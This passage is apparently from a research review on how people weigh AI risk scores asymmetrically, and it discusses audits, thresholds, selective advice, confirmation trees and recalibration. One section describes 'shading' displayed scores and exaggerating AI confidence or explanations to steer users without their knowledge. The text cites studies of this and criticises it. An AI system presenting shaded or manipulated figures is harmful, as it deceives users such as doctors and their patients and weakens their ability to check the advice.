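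An auditor also has to account for how far each estimate can move before it reaches the end of the scale. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) offers a method, although it studies AI models revising a patient's risk of needing ventilation, not people taking advice. It divides each rise by the room left above the previous estimate and each fall by the room left below. It then repeats the comparison among estimates of similar size and among estimates with similar errors. When the evidence was moderate or strong, the models still responded more to signs that a patient was getting worse than to signs of improvement.

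An audit can find an asymmetry but can't correct it. Its main drawback is the time it takes from people, some of whom will enter a careless first estimate to see the score sooner, which makes the measured weights meaningless. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between two groups' asymmetries takes about 530 independent responses per group in each direction, or more than 2,100 in total, if weights vary as much as the family doctors' did.

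### Showing the decision threshold

Software could show the decision threshold next to the score, as in "Score 2%, referral threshold 3%". This should help people who count the cost of a missed case twice, because it reminds them that the threshold already allows for that cost.

No experiment has tested whether this changes the balance between upward and downward weights. The family doctors are a promising group to test, because few of them mentioned the 3% threshold behind their guidelines. Researchers could show the threshold to a random half of them. If double counting is the problem, the doctors who see the threshold should give low scores more weight. If they instead prefer to refer patients even when the risk is very low, their estimates should stay the same.

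A threshold also turns the score into something close to a recommendation. Doctors may fear blame if they don't refer a patient who scores just above it, which could make them rely more on high scores. A threshold can also hide disagreement about where it should be set. In the second cancer experiment, some doctors would accept so many needless referrals that their own threshold was near 1%. Recording the risk estimate and the decision in separate fields would at least show whether a doctor disagrees with the score or with the threshold.

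### Choosing when to advise

Showing people the score only in some cases can improve accuracy. But if the policy that chooses those cases is trained only on whether the score is closer to the outcome than the person's own estimate, it can show mostly scores below people's estimates when the event is uncommon.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, use a different criterion. For each case, they estimate the expected loss from people's decisions with and without the advice:

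value of information = expected loss without advice − expected loss with advice

Their policy shows advice only where this value is positive, starting with the highest values if the amount of advice is limited. For yes-or-no decisions, they estimate people's error rates separately for cases where the true answer is yes and cases where it is no. Suppose the true answer is yes in 30% of cases like this one. If advice reduces the error rate from 40% to 25% when the answer is yes, and from 20% to 15% when it is no, its value is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 fewer errors per 100 cases.

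Estimating each type of error separately shows a designer which type the advice prevents. But the method treats people's reactions to advice as fixed. If doctors ignore reassuring advice, there is no value in showing it, and the learned policy will withhold it.

In two user studies, Giacchetta and colleagues found that their policy did as well as or better than letting people choose when to see the advice, depending on the task. People seemed to follow advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it. The studies did not compare advice above people's own estimates with advice below them.

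A designer who uses selective advice should count how many scores fall above and below people's own estimates, before and after selection. If half of all scores are above but only 30% of those shown are, the policy is changing the average estimate. Training the policy on how much a score reduces the error, instead of on whether the score is closer to the truth, may correct this with little loss of accuracy. Forcing the share of upward scores to be the same before and after selection is simpler, but it requires showing some advice that is predicted to be useless.

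### Combining judgments by formula

An organisation can also stop asking people to revise their answers after seeing an AI's advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a rule called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

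They compared the tree with ordinary AI advice in ten datasets, which contain more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people.

| Task | Estimated gain in accuracy over AI advice (percentage points) | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 6.6 | 49% |
| Predicting rearrest | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin cancer, first dataset | 4.7 | 35% |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 4.6 | 42% |
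| Skin cancer, second dataset | 3.3 | 33% |
| Judging news headlines | 3.0 | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 | 20% |
| Sentiment of book reviews | 2.2 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 1.1 | 25% |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | 0.3 | 30% |

The pooled gain was 4.45 points, but more than half of the cases came from the rearrest dataset. The simple average of the ten gains was about 3.4 points.

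If each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and their errors are unrelated, the tree is right with probability

pq + p²(1 − q) + pq(1 − p)

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, but the AI and the second person are right. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, the total is about 83%.

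The tree's advantage came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who received the AI's answer as advice adopted it in only 34% of these cases, whereas the second person in the tree reached it independently in 71%. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. Advised people kept their correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person supported it only 47%. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

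The comparison somewhat favors the tree, because the tree uses 1.2 to 1.5 people per case and the advised group uses one. Berger and colleagues calculated the tree's results from judgments that people had made without AI, so they have not shown how it works in a clinic. The tree also does badly when people have little skill. It was less accurate than advice with explanations in 3 of 16 comparisons, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people working alone identified only 51% of the time.

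The tree prevents asymmetric revision because nobody revises their estimate. It doesn't remove caution, though. If most doctors refer too readily, the second doctor will usually side with the first against a negative AI result. The tree caught more true positives than advice did in all ten datasets, but cleared more true negatives in only half of them.

For numerical estimates, the software could calculate the final figure, for example by moving every estimate 40% of the way to the score. This gives equal weight to scores above and below the person's estimate, though equal weights are not always best. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites a proof that no fixed rule for combining two well-calibrated predictors, apart from trivial ones, can guarantee doing at least as well as the worse one.

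People may also game a formula they know. If the software averages the two figures and the score is 2%, a doctor who wants a final estimate of 8% can enter 14%. The doctor should therefore keep the final decision on referral, which leaves less reason to enter a false estimate.

### Shading the displayed score

A more controversial option is to change the number people see so that their expected reaction brings them to the right place:

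displayed score = initial estimate + desired movement / expected weight

Suppose a designer wants doctors to close 40% of the gap between their own estimate and the model's score, but they close 50% when the score is higher and 30% when it is lower. If the model's actual score is 30%, a doctor who starts at 20% should move up 4 points, so the designer has to show 28%. A doctor who starts at 40% should move down 4 points, so the designer has to show 26.7%. Both doctors end up where the designer intended, but they see different scores for the same patient, and neither sees the actual score.

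*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) showed that a related distortion could improve accuracy. Participants answered two-choice questions about paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and people's incomes, then saw advice that seemed to come from an AI but was really the average answer of earlier participants. The advice's stated confidence was roughly accurate, so advice with 80% confidence was right about 80% of the time.

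The researchers modeled whether people changed their answers after advice and by how much, then used the model to choose how far to exaggerate the advice's confidence. The exaggeration never changed which answer the advice favored. New American participants, 50 for each task, saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration raised accuracy in nearly all tasks. Among British participants, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

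Vodrahalli and colleagues exaggerated the advice they showed people, who had been making too little use of it even though it was better than their own judgment. The exaggeration led people to use the advice more. It was equally strong for both possible answers, so the experiment does not show whether altering advice can correct a tendency to move more in one direction than the other. The researchers accepted that their method could mislead users and said it was not yet suitable for practical use.

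*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) was less encouraging. People identified cities with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its advice improved their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in the group where its average stated confidence was also 70%, by 7.2 points where it was 80%, and by 6.5 points where it was 60%. The result may differ from the 2022 one because this AI was only slightly better than people working alone, who were right 65% of the time, so people had less to gain from following it more closely.

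*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* extends this idea to an advisor that expects a person to consult another AI as well. The advisor predicts the other AI's recommendation and shifts its own in the opposite direction. For example, if the right forecast is 100 and the other AI recommends 120, the advisor recommends 80. Participants in the forecasting game did not know about this policy. Their average error was 24.9 with counteracting advice and 30.3 with ordinary advice, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher, so the policy may not have helped.

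The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers calculated the counteracting advice from the correct answer, so averaging the two recommendations would have given a perfect forecast every time. Participants still made errors, partly because they gave weight to their own first estimates.

### Objections to shading

The most obvious objection to shading is that it misleads people. With the same weights and 40% target, a doctor who starts at 15% when the true score is 4% would see a score of about 0.3%, so a patient above the 3% referral threshold would appear to have almost no risk. The family doctors adopted the score fully in about a quarter of their responses, and a doctor who did so here would not refer the patient. The record would also mislead a colleague who read it later.

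People may also fail to protect themselves. Only 26% of participants who used the overconfident AI in Li and colleagues' experiment recognised the overconfidence. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that altered explanations could steer people toward particular decisions, for helpful or harmful purposes, and that people often noticed nothing wrong.

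Telling people about the distortion does not solve the problem. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback during practice. Most recognised the distortion, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, even though these were as accurate as before. They rejected more correct advice, and their accuracy improved by only 8.0 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for people whose AI stated its confidence accurately.

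Shading also stops working as intended when people change how they react to advice. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people use an AI's stated confidence to judge whether its answer was right, with feedback after each of 50 trials. Those with an overconfident AI improved from 55% correct in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. Doctors rarely get such quick feedback, so they would probably learn more slowly. But if a doctor's weight on downward advice rose from 0.3 to 0.5, a displayed gap of 13.3 points would move the doctor's estimate by 6.7 points instead of the intended 4.

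No single adjustment could suit everyone, because even stable reactions differ between people. When participants in the forecasting game had to enter a code to see the personal assistant's advice, 20 of the 69 never obtained it in ten rounds and 3 obtained it every time.

Shading also makes it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. A doctor who follows a shaded score and misses a cancer has acted on a figure the model never produced. It would be unfair to blame the doctor for trusting it, and the model's developer can say the original score was sound.

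Defenders can reply that no display is neutral. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, treat the display of an AI's output as something for the designer to optimise, because people's responses depend on whether and how they see the prediction. Even an accurate score has predictable effects if doctors are known to misread it, and a designer who leaves it unchanged is partly responsible for those effects.

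Designers can't avoid influencing people, but that doesn't make a false number as acceptable as a true one. They can also influence people by adding a threshold line or by asking for an estimate before showing the score. Designers should try these options before altering the score, because they leave users with a true score that they can check and use for other purposes.

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, propose something between the two. Their system switches between a model trained to agree with people where they are confident and another trained to be accurate where they are not. In simulated decisions based on real people's accuracy and confidence, switching improved accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI. The system doesn't alter the numbers people see, but it sometimes selects advice because people will like it, which raises much the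 same objection.

Designers can adapt a score more honestly by using the person's own estimate as evidence. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) shows that even well-calibrated confidence can be hard to use when people have other information, because the best policy may sometimes be to trust less confident advice more. Designers can address this by recalibrating the AI's confidence within groups of cases where people were similarly confident. Two doctors could still see different scores for the same patient, but each score would be the actual frequency of the outcome in cases like theirs.

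Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested recalibration with a card-guessing game. It raised the rate at which people made the best guess by about 2 percentage points. The gain was small, and the experiment did not compare upward and downward advice, but the method doesn't require deceiving anyone.

### What researchers have tested

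None of these experiments measured whether a remedy reduced the difference between upward and downward weights. The closest evidence concerns differences between groups.

| Remedy | Closest evidence on directional asymmetry | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for an estimate first | Racial difference in upward influence fell from 0.38 to 0.07, partly because the measure changed | Time, careless first estimates |
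| Showing the threshold | None | May act as a recommendation |
| Selective advice | Racial difference in influence disappeared, but no weights by direction | May show mostly one direction |
| Combining by formula | None, but asymmetric revision is impossible | More staff, or less control for the user |
| Shading the score | None | Misleads users |

### An audit for an organisation's own records

An organisation can look for directional asymmetry with data it could collect in normal use:

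1. Record each person's initial estimate, the score exactly as they saw it, their final estimate and their decision. Add the group the case belongs to and, later, the outcome. Keep the cases where the software withheld the score.
2. Separate upward from downward advice, and keep the people who did not move. Leaving them out inflates the average weight, as it would have in the pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, and hides part of the asymmetry if people ignore one kind of advice more often.
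3. Compare the two directions among cases with similar initial estimates and gaps of similar size. Report both the average weights and the regression slopes, and decide on the smallest gap to include before looking at the results.
4. In a small random sample of cases, ask for a second estimate just before showing the score. This measures how far estimates drift without advice, and nobody has to decide without the score.
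5. Repeat the comparison for each group, and test whether the asymmetries differ from each other.
6. Use the average-shift formula to find how far the asymmetry moves estimates, then count the decisions that would change if both weights were equal. A large asymmetry far from any threshold may need no action, while a small one near a threshold may affect many people.
7. Where outcomes are available, calculate the best weight for each direction before trying to make the weights equal, since one kind of advice may deserve more trust. Then introduce one remedy for a random half of the users and repeat the audit.
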